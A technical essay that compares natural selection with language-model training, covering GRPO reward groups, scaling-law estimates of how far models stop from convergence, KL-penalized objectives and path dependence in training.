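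Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −1.

If all eight answers receive the same reward, the advantage formula divides zero by zero, so programs set every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, although a separate penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, if the developer uses one, may still have an effect. This is the training counterpart of "no scope for selection", because equal rewards have zero covariance with every property of the answers, just as equal offspring counts have zero covariance with every p-score.

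When rewards are either 0 or 1, the update is zero if the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. If all are correct, no better answer exists, and the group resembles the optimal population of Link 1. If all are wrong, they are equally suboptimal, as in Link 2, and a correct answer would spread if one appeared. A developer who knows that the highest possible reward is 1 can easily tell these cases apart, but a biologist looking at a population with constant gene frequencies usually cannot.

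On hard prompts, every answer in a group often fails. If each answer has a 0.01 probability of being correct and the program draws eight, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. It takes 13 groups on average to find one with a correct answer. The table gives the share of groups with uniform rewards for other cases.

| Probability of a correct answer | 8 samples | 32 samples | 256 samples |
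|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An unsampled better answer corresponds only roughly to potential for selection. A mutation that has not occurred is absent from the population, and Harper notes that an absent type stays absent under the replicator equation. A model with a table of logits gives every answer some probability, and *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that exact natural-gradient updates keep these probabilities above zero at every finite step. A correct answer may therefore be missing from the sampled group but still possible under the policy, in which case the policy has scope for selection even though the group has none.

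Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforce-Ada* that this often happens. A small mathematics model solved 26.5 per cent of a set of problems with one attempt each, but 81.3 per cent at least once in 256 attempts. They conclude that most uniform groups result from too few samples rather than the model's limits. This is convincing for problems with success rates like those in the table, but a correct answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never be sampled in practice.

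### Filtering, extra samples and easier tasks

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) extends the point about uniform groups to nearly uniform ones. It proves that the size of a GRPO update, excluding the KL penalty, is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This limit is highest when half the answers are correct, but it is only an upper limit, so the model does not necessarily learn the most from such prompts.

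One remedy is to discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced this technique as "dynamic sampling", reports that it raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. The experiment added it to several other changes, so the gain may depend on them. By contrast, in the experiments of *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked around step 75, and each step required more computation.

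Filtering also has a drawback in principle, because it discards the prompts with the most room for improvement along with those the model has mastered. Xiong and colleagues instead give hard prompts more samples, and in one version they keep sampling until they have enough correct answers. They report that this made training up to twice as fast for the same number of samples.

The method also changes the training objective, although it looks like an improvement in sampling. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average probability of success, *p*, whereas this method's objective is based on the average of log *p*. The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, so a small gain on a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 counts 80 times as much as the same gain at a rate of 0.8.

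Even after the model samples a good answer, the algorithm may restrict how much more likely that answer becomes. GRPO normally limits how far the probability of each token can change between rounds of sampling. *DAPO* points out that with the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is practically unconstrained. Among its other changes, it raises the upper limit to 28 per cent. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by increasing the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts.

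All these methods need at least one success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when there are none. They asked a small model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given end point. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found one. Standard training failed, and so did three methods designed for rare rewards. One credits each intermediate step according to how much it raises the chance of success, but that chance was zero before and after every step.

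The model eventually learned to solve the hard networks when the training mixture included an equal number of easier ones, with five branches of five nodes. When the easier networks had only two branches, however, the model learned to explore two and then commit, which does not work for ten. When their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

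This result is similar to the case of the bacteria that could evolve citrate use only after certain earlier mutations. It also makes the feasible set hard to define for a trained model, because whether the same network could learn the task with the same algorithm depended on what else was in the training data.

### Two users, one prompt

Heterozygote advantage leaves a population at equilibrium even though its members differ in fitness. Training can reach a similar equilibrium if the model cannot distinguish two situations that require different answers.

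Suppose that users ask a chatbot for the emergency telephone number. Sixty per cent are in the United States, where it is 911, and the rest are in Britain, where it is 999. The prompt gives no hint of the location, and the grader accepts a single number, the right one for that user. If the model answers 911 with probability *q*, its expected reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)

Expected reward is highest, at 0.6, when *q* is 1 and the model always answers 911. American conversations then earn 1 and British ones earn 0. On Grafen's wide definition there is scope for selection, since a hypothetical p-score of 1 for American conversations and 0 for British ones has a covariance of 0.24 with reward. But the model receives identical text in both cases, so no change to its weights can make it answer them differently, and no available update raises the expected reward.

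A stable mixture, as in the sickle-cell case, appears if the objective is the average logarithm of the success rate, as in the method of Xiong and colleagues. The model then maximizes

0.6 log *q* + 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

which is highest at *q* = 0.6. Most groups of eight answers would contain both numbers, so their rewards would differ, but the pushes from American and British users cancel on average. If *q* rises to 0.7, the British users' pushes outweigh the others and bring it back. The expected reward at this resting point is only 0.52.

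The causes differ, since Mendelian inheritance breaks up the best genotype while the model lacks information, but the remedies are similar. Adding the user's location to the prompt makes a perfect score possible, and a chromosome carrying both A and B would do the same for malaria resistance. Whether a model that always answers 911 is optimal depends on the feasible set, as it did for the animal that could not hear its predator.

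### Gradients need no variants

Pretraining resembles selection much less than reinforcement learning does. Selection can favour only variants that exist, and reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model has produced. In pretraining, the data supply the correct next token, and the training program calculates how to make it more probable, even if the model would almost never have chosen it.

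The difference in strength is large for unlikely tokens. For a token with probability *p*, the slope of log *p* with respect to its own logit is 1 − *p*, while the slope of *p* itself, which matters for expected reward, is *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.0001, the first slope is 10,000 times the second. The logarithmic objective of Xiong and colleagues removes this difference on average, but their program still has to sample a correct answer before it can learn from it.

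Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, argues that selection and gradient descent nevertheless share one mathematical form:

Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or weights, *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each, *M* is a matrix that rescales the step, *b* covers other systematic changes, and ξ is noise. In an evolving population, *M* contains the variances and covariances of the traits, and *f* comes from a regression of fitness on them. As the population concentrates around a single point, the regression slopes approach the gradient, so gradient descent is the limiting case of a population with one member.

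The mathematics is sound, but the unification drops the condition that Grafen's links depend on. In a population without heritable variation, *M* is zero and selection stops. In gradient descent the developer chooses *M*, so a single set of weights keeps changing without any variation, as the one weight *x* did when it moved towards 3. "No selectable variation" therefore has a clear meaning for a model's answers but not for its weights. After deriving the law, Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

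### One set of weights

Treating the answers as the population creates a difficulty of its own. Individual organisms carry their own genes, and Grafen's test for potential for selection changes one individual's phenotype while leaving the rest alone. A model's answers all come from the same weights. Raising the probability of answer *a* to prompt *x*, with advantage *A* and step size η, changes the log-probability of answer *b* to another prompt *z* by approximately

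η*A* ∇log π(*a*|*x*) · ∇log π(*b*|*z*)

This product is zero in a table whenever the prompts differ, but usually not in a neural network, which is how practice on small networks could help with large ones in the path-finding experiment. It can also be negative, and then learning one task makes another worse.

The same weights affect a model's answers to many prompts, much as a gene can affect several traits. This sharing undermines a simple reading of Grafen's links. Even when all the answers in a prompt's group earn the same reward, including when all are correct, updates from other prompts can change the model's behaviour on that prompt. A claim that the model has reached equilibrium therefore has to cover all its prompts together.

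Critics of the evolution analogy use such differences to argue more broadly that what evolution produced is poor evidence about what training will produce. Evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn during an animal's life from signals such as hunger and pain. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, millions of times, calculating a direction for each adjustment. Their view would fit the prediction, listed in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, that reward builds up habits instead of becoming the model's aim.

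The critics are right that one cannot infer the character of a trained model from the character of evolved animals. The covariance results do not depend on that inference, since they follow from the definitions of the training algorithms. But they give little reason to expect an optimal policy, because they show how reward changes a policy at a given step, not how far the policy ends up from the best one.

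### Objectives that change during training

Developers also intervene in ways that have no counterpart in natural selection. They choose the prompts, discard some and reweight others, and they may change the reward itself. *DAPO* added a penalty for answers longer than about 16,000 tokens, and Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for unwanted traits that hitchhike. Between training runs, developers test the model and decide whether to release it or train it again, which adds a second kind of selection with different criteria.

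Training is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection, because a breeder can change the selection criteria to correct the animals. Natural environments also change, but not for that purpose. Soubki and colleagues describe the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected them only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. If he had disliked the ears, he could have started selecting against them. The later foxes would then have shown the effects of both criteria without necessarily being the best possible animals by either.

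## How far training stops from its limit

Developers train a model for a limited number of steps. To tell how far the finished model is from a maximum, one first has to define convergence, a word researchers use for at least four different states: the weights have stopped moving, the loss has stopped falling, the loss has reached its lowest available value, or the model's behaviour has stopped changing, whether or not its weights have.

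All four happen together in the earlier example of one weight that moves towards 3, but not in a problem that is only slightly more complicated.

### A loss with no lowest point

A classifier has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and one training example with features 1 and 0. Its score is the sum of each feature times its weight, which is *w*₁ for this example. A positive score gives the right label. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), the pretraining loss for a choice between two options. Gradient descent starts at *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, with a step size of 1.

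| Steps | *w*₁ | Loss | Angle from the limiting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 90° |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.099 | 24° |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 8.2° |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 4.1° |

The predicted label is correct from the first step, and the loss soon looks flat. But *w*₁ never stops growing, because a larger value always gives a slightly lower loss and no finite value gives zero. The last column matters for new examples, whose predicted labels depend on the ratio of the two weights. The training example provides no information about *w*₂, which stays at 1, so the influence of *w*₂ fades only as *w*₁ grows. Getting within one degree of the limiting direction would take about 10²⁵ steps.

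Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this is the general pattern for linear classifiers when some choice of weights labels every training example correctly. After *t* steps the weights are

**w**(*t*) = **ŵ** log *t* + **ρ**(*t*)

Here **ŵ** points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, and the remainder **ρ** stays bounded for almost all datasets. The proof has two main ideas. First, moving further in any direction that separates the classes always lowers the loss, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. Second, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its score, so nearly all of the gradient eventually comes from the examples with the lowest scores, which are the ones closest to the boundary.

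The loss therefore shrinks like 1/*t*, while the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. This helps explain why classifiers can keep improving after they stop making mistakes on their training data. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found a faster rate, log *t*/√*t*, for step sizes that grow to make up for the vanishing gradient.

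The theorem shows that it may be impossible to train even a very simple model until convergence. It does not describe a language model, because no model can predict text perfectly, and a penalty on large weights would also create a finite minimum. Soudry and his co-authors add that other training algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, can lead to a different limiting direction.

### Flat is not lowest

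The loss can be flat while the weights are still moving, although in practice people usually take a flat loss as their sign that training has finished. In the one-weight example, with the loss (*x* − 3)² and a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the weight jumps from 0 to 6, back to 0, and so on forever. The loss is 9 at both points, so it stays flat even though the weight never gets any closer to the minimum.

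Loss can also level off and then fall again. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) analyses small networks whose loss descends, reaches a second plateau and then descends again when the distributions of the input and output weights diverge. A developer who stopped training on that plateau would have no sign that the loss was going to fall further.

Many training programs stop when the loss on held-out text has not improved for a set number of checks, called the patience. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) describes several models that stopped this way at a higher loss than the researchers had predicted from models of other sizes. When the researchers increased the patience, the loss fell significantly further and reached the predicted value, so the original setting had stopped training before the models converged.

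On large text datasets, training may never meet even a generous convergence criterion. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) reports that even its smallest models had not converged after 130 billion tokens, and that training four times longer lowered the loss of models with 15 million weights by another 0.05. It concludes that convergence is not a suitable criterion at this scale.

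### Measuring the distance to a limit nobody reaches

If no run reaches the limit, its location has to come from extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a curve to their final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵃ* + *B*/*Dᵇ*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is there because a network with *N* weights does worse than the ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. The third is there because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text, so the model "is not trained to convergence".

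The law gives two shortfalls, depending on the standard of comparison. If the same network could train forever on fresh text, the third term, the data term, would vanish and the loss would approach *E* + *A*/*Nᵃ*. The data term is therefore the shortfall from the best this network could do. The shortfall from an ideal predictor is the sum of the last two terms. Choosing between these standards is the same kind of decision as choosing a feasible set in biology.

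### Why developers stop early

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large network briefly or a small one for longer. The cost is roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the best compromise at OpenAI, using an earlier law in which *S* is the number of training steps:

*L* = (*N*_c/*N*)^0.076 + (*S*_c/*S*)^0.76

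At the best split of computation between training steps and network size, shifting a little from one to the other does not lower the loss. This requires 0.076 times the first term to equal 0.76 times the second, so the second term must be a tenth of the first, which is the loss of the fully trained network. The most efficient run therefore stops when its loss is still about 10 per cent above the converged value. Removing nine-tenths of that excess would take 10^(1/0.76), or about 21, times as many steps, and the same computation would lower the loss more if used to train a larger network.

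Kaplan and his co-authors concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should build a network about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found instead that size and data should grow at about the same rate, which at their scale meant roughly 20 tokens for every weight. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions in a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early parts of training runs.

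The two teams agreed on stopping early but disagreed about how much to train. Under Hoffmann's law, the loss for a given amount of computation is lowest when *a* times the size term equals *b* times the data term. The exponents *a* and *b* are similar, so an efficient run ends with a data term about as large as the size term. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to weights is proportional to *C*^((*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)), where *C* is the amount of computation. If *a* and *b* were equal, the ratio would stay constant.

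### The corrected constants

Hoffmann's published constants for the curve that measures how far models are from convergence turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, fitted the curve again and got different constants. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's co-authors then explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it converged.

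| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *a* | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| *b* | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Extra data needed to halve the data term | 11.4 times | 6.65 times |

Chinchilla's loss under the corrected law is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.974. The last term, the data term, makes the loss about 4 per cent higher than the lowest this network could reach. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, a gap of 0.075 means the model gives the right token about 7 per cent less probability, on geometric average, than it would after endless training.

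Halving the gap would take 6.65 times as much text (2^(1/0.3658)), or 9.3 trillion tokens. Cutting it to a tenth would take 540 times as much, or about 760 trillion tokens.

The shortfall may also be concentrated in a few tokens. The same average of 0.075 could come from a model that was perfect on 99 tokens out of 100 and gave the remaining one about 1/1,800 of the probability it should have. A small average shortfall is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in rare situations.

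### What recent models do

According to the survey, 20 tokens per weight minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model also has to pay to run it, and a smaller network is cheaper to run. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, report that developers of small and medium-sized models typically train them on far more text than the efficient amount, while the largest models often stay close to it.

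Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, still among the most computation-intensive open models in early 2026, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. In 2025, Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and the smallest has only 0.6 billion weights. The table applies the corrected law to these and other models.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Size term | Data term |
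|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| OpenCoder-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2 trillion | 1,350 | 0.310 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 0.427 | 0.023 |

The last three rows are only illustrations, because the developers of those models used different text and divided it into tokens differently, and Qwen3-0.6B is far outside the range of the original runs. Still, the table shows clearly enough that heavy training brings a small network close to its own limit, where it does much worse than a larger network. Qwen3-0.6B has the smallest data term in the table but the largest total shortfall.

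The limit is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give *E* a standard error of 0.03, which is 40 per cent of Chinchilla's data term. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the one from the usual procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's computation, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of the difference came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data it remained large even among curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit.

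Such errors matter in practice. Czech and his co-authors estimate that a popular shortcut for fitting these laws, applied to Meta's data, overestimates the best number of tokens at Llama 3's scale by about 60 per cent, which would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget. The bacterial fitness curves posed the same difficulty, because the estimated distance to the ceiling depended on which curve one fitted.

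### Stopping to avoid overfitting

Developers sometimes stop training even when they could afford to continue and doing so would lower the loss on the training data. When text is scarce, they have to reuse it, and the model begins to memorize accidental features of its examples. Its loss on new text then rises while its training loss continues to fall. Developers therefore usually keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out text.

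Kaplan's team derived a rough lower limit for the number of steps before this happens:

*S*_stop ≥ *S*_c / (*L*(*N*, *D*) − *L*(*N*, ∞))^(1/0.76)

The difference in the brackets is how much the limited dataset raises the final loss, and *S*_c is about 2,100. If the limited dataset raises the final loss by 0.1, the developer should train for at least 43,000 steps. If it raises the loss by only 0.02, the minimum is about 360,000 steps.

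This kind of stopping makes the shortfall deliberate, because the developer cares about performance on new text and uses the training objective only as a means to that end. Soudry's team showed that a classifier can become more accurate on new examples while its held-out loss gets worse. A rule based on held-out loss would stop training such a classifier too soon.

### Weights that never come to rest

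In the standard theory of gradient descent, the gradient provably shrinks to zero under suitable assumptions, so the weights approach a stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested this by training an image classifier, ResNet-101, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Whenever they held the step size constant, the loss levelled off but the gradient stayed about as large as before. One run lasted 300 passes through the data and made no clear progress after about 50, yet its gradient did not shrink. A language model called Transformer-XL behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images, the gradient could go to zero.

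The gradient was a poor guide to progress in later measurements too. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that the gradient hardly fell during the training of GPT-2, an early language model, and even rose during training on ImageNet, while the loss kept improving. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that in a common type of layer, the ratio of gradient to weights settles at a level above zero if the step size stays constant.

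Zhang and his co-authors explain how the loss can be flat while the weights keep moving by looking at averages over time. The jumping weight in the earlier example never settles, but over many steps it spends half its time at 0 and half at 6, so its average loss is constant. They prove that in a broad class of cases the change in the time-averaged loss goes to zero even though the weights need not settle. The theorem does not restrict the value at which the loss settles, so it does not show that training has reached a maximum or come near one.

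A network's behavior can be much steadier than its weights. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. The weights followed different paths, but test accuracy ended up fluctuating within the same range in all four. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) found that in most of its networks the pattern of active units stabilized earlier than the weights, typically by more than a factor of three. The weights' movement can be more or less orderly, depending partly on the step size. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, found signs of both regular and chaotic paths in a network with only 83 weights.

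The most detailed evidence from a language model comes from Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* (2026). He followed OpenCoder-1.5B through two trillion tokens of training at a constant step size and studied 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". For each element he identified its carriers, the 5 per cent of the network's 147,456 internal units that responded to it most strongly. Python's grammar restricts what can follow 16 of these elements, so for those he could also measure how well the model predicted the next token.

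On these predictions, the loss reached its floor within the first 4 per cent of training, but the set of carriers never stabilized for any of the 169 elements. Only 14 per cent of the units that were carriers at the 4 per cent mark were still carriers at the end. Wilam then switched units off to see which the model relied on. Removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the old carriers raised it by only 0.14 more, a difference he could not distinguish from chance.

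So the model kept doing the same thing while the parts that did it changed. Similarly, in some biological populations, mutations keep replacing one another while average fitness stays the same. A claim about what a model's behaviour maximizes can still hold while the weights keep changing, because the claim is about behaviour.

However, Wilam's result covers some of the easiest predictions a code model makes. Even for these, 7 of 23 loss measurements ended clearly below their earlier floors in a separate branch of the run, where the developers gradually reduced the step size. The mixture of training text changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

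### How fast reward approaches its maximum

In reinforcement learning, the best possible policy for a prompt gives all its probability to the best answer. A model that turns logits into probabilities can do this only if the best answer's logit is infinitely far above the others, so, as with the logistic loss, no finite weights reach the maximum.

For a model that is just a table of logits, with a single prompt and fixed rewards, a short argument shows that the ordinary policy gradient nevertheless gets arbitrarily close. Let *R*\* be the highest reward, *J* the expected reward and π\* the probability of the best answer, assuming that only one answer is best. The slope of *J* with respect to that answer's logit is π\*(*R*\* − *J*). With very small steps, *J* rises at a rate equal to the sum of all the squared slopes, so

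d*J*/d*t* ≥ π\*²(*R*\* − *J*)²

If π\* never falls below some positive number *c*, it follows that

*R*\* − *J* ≤ 1/(*c*²*t*)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that such a *c* always exists, and extended the result to tasks with many successive decisions. Their proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

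The guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because *c* may be tiny. Suppose there are two answers with rewards of 1 and 0. Raising the probability of the correct one from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 54 units of time, where one unit is one step at a step size of 1. Starting from 0.001, it takes 506. Training is just as slow near its limit, taking another 54 units to go from 0.5 to 0.99 and 506 to go from 0.5 to 0.999.

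Long answers make the problem far worse. Suppose an answer has *n* tokens, the model gets a reward of 1 only if all of them are right, and each is right with probability 1/2 at the start. The chance of success is then 2^(−*n*), and the first step, at a step size of 1, raises the log-odds of each correct token by the same amount, which is about a thousandth for ten tokens and a billionth for thirty. The limit is still perfect success, but the time needed to get near it grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

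Such delays can also occur when rewards are less sparse. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), Li, Wei and colleagues constructed tasks in which the number of steps the method needs grows at least exponentially with the horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy.

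These are worst cases for tables, and neural networks can do better by carrying over what they learn from one prompt to another. Real training also has difficulties that the theorems leave out. For example, it stalls completely when all the answers in a group get equal rewards. Finding out how close actual models come to a maximum therefore requires measurement.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues provided the most systematic measurements in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

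*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*_max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*k*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *C* is the computation spent so far, and *R*_max is the ceiling. At *C*_mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *k* determines how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.6 and *k* is 1, it reaches 0.4 at *C*_mid. It needs nine times as much computation to make 90 per cent of the possible gain and reach 0.56. Curves fitted to the earlier part of a run predicted the rest well, including for one run of 100,000 hours.

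In these experiments, the ceiling depended on the training recipe, while many smaller design choices mainly affected how quickly a model approached it. A fitted ceiling is therefore specific to the recipe and starting model. If every problem in the set has a solution, the best attainable success rate is 1, but a model may level off at 0.6.

### A penalty that moves the limit

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the model they started with. Write π₀ for the starting policy. The objective is then

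E[*R*] − β KL(π, π₀)

The second part contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)), which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use the penalty to preserve what the model learned in pretraining and to limit the damage if the grader rewards the wrong things.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Define

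π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) e^(*R*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

E[*R*] − β KL(π, π₀) = β log *Z* − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. Training that converges perfectly ends with each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(*R*/β).

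If a correct answer starts with probability 0.01 and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0, the outcome depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

| β | Final probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 |

With β at 0.5, a model that always gave the correct answer would receive a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 100, or 2.30, for a total of −1.30. The starting model incurs no penalty and scores 0.01. The best policy scores 0.031, although it is wrong 93 per cent of the time.

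The formula has the same form as Ω(φ) e^(ν*F*(φ)), which describes a finite population that mutation and drift keep away from its fitness peak. The starting probability replaces the number of genotypes, Ω, and 1/β replaces ν, so a strong penalty has the same effect as a small population.

Unlike the pure reward, the penalized objective has its maximum at finite logits, provided that every answer starts with some probability. A table of logits can therefore converge in all four senses at once: its weights stop changing, its objective is level and at its highest attainable value, and its behaviour stops changing. With β at 0.5, the converged model still gets only 7 per cent of the reward.

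## What early training leaves behind

A penalty for moving away from the starting model is designed to make the result of training depend on its history. Early training can also have a lasting effect when the objective has no such penalty, however long training continues.

A training objective can fail to determine the final model. Training may stop while the model still falls short of the best score. Models that behave differently may also have the same score, and events early in training may then decide which of them a run ends with. This lasting influence of early training on the final model is called path dependence. It is clearest among tied models, but it can also lower the final score, much as earlier mutations decided which of Lenski's bacterial populations could evolve to eat citrate. Longer training reduces the shortfall but need not remove path dependence, because gradient descent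 has nothing to correct in a model that already has the best score.

### Two weights and one training example

Consider a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from two inputs. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1, so the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². Any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero.

The slope of the loss is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1) for both weights. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves them by the same amount, and the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ never changes.

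| Starting weights | Final weights | Final loss | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both runs converge in weights, loss and behaviour, each to the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. Further training on this example would never bring them together.

The second starting point could be the product of earlier training. A model that begins at (0, 0) and first learns to answer 0.8 to the input (1, 0) arrives at exactly (0.8, 0). If the developer then switches to the other example, the final answer of 0.9 still reflects the first one. Mixing the two examples throughout training would remove the ambiguity, because only the weights (0.8, 0.2) fit both.

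Developers often use weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Adding 0.001 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss breaks the tie in favour of equal weights. With a step size of 0.1, each step then multiplies the difference between the weights by 0.9998.

| Steps from (0.8, 0) | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 3,500 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 |
| 22,000 | 0.50 |

The loss is nearly flat after 20 steps, but the difference takes about 3,500 steps to halve. A developer who stopped when the loss levelled off would therefore keep almost all of the influence of early training. Whether longer training removes path dependence depends on whether, and how strongly, anything besides the original loss separates the tied models.

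### Several tests that can disagree

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, defines path dependence more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. It divides path dependence into eight properties that researchers could test separately. One is how much runs differ when only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data, changes. Others are whether researchers can predict the final model from its state halfway through training, whether the effects of early interventions last, and whether internal mechanisms that form early survive. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties tend to go together, but say they have no proof.

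In the two-weight model, the tests can give different results. If every run starts very close to (0, 0), all seeds give an answer of about 0.5 and the outcome looks independent of history. But a short period of early training on the input (1, 0) would move the final answer to 0.9. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the effect of an early intervention would fade.

### Early experiments on images and sentences

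Animals whose vision is blurred during a critical period early in life may never see normally, even if their eyes later recover. In 2019, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for a similar period in an image classifier. They trained it on blurred photographs for varying numbers of passes through the data, then on sharp ones for another 160. If the blur lasted for more than about 40 passes, the classifier never fully recovered. After 140 blurred passes, its final error rate was about 18 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a classifier that had seen only sharp images. Training first on upside-down photographs did no lasting damage of this kind, so the effect depended on what was missing from the early images.

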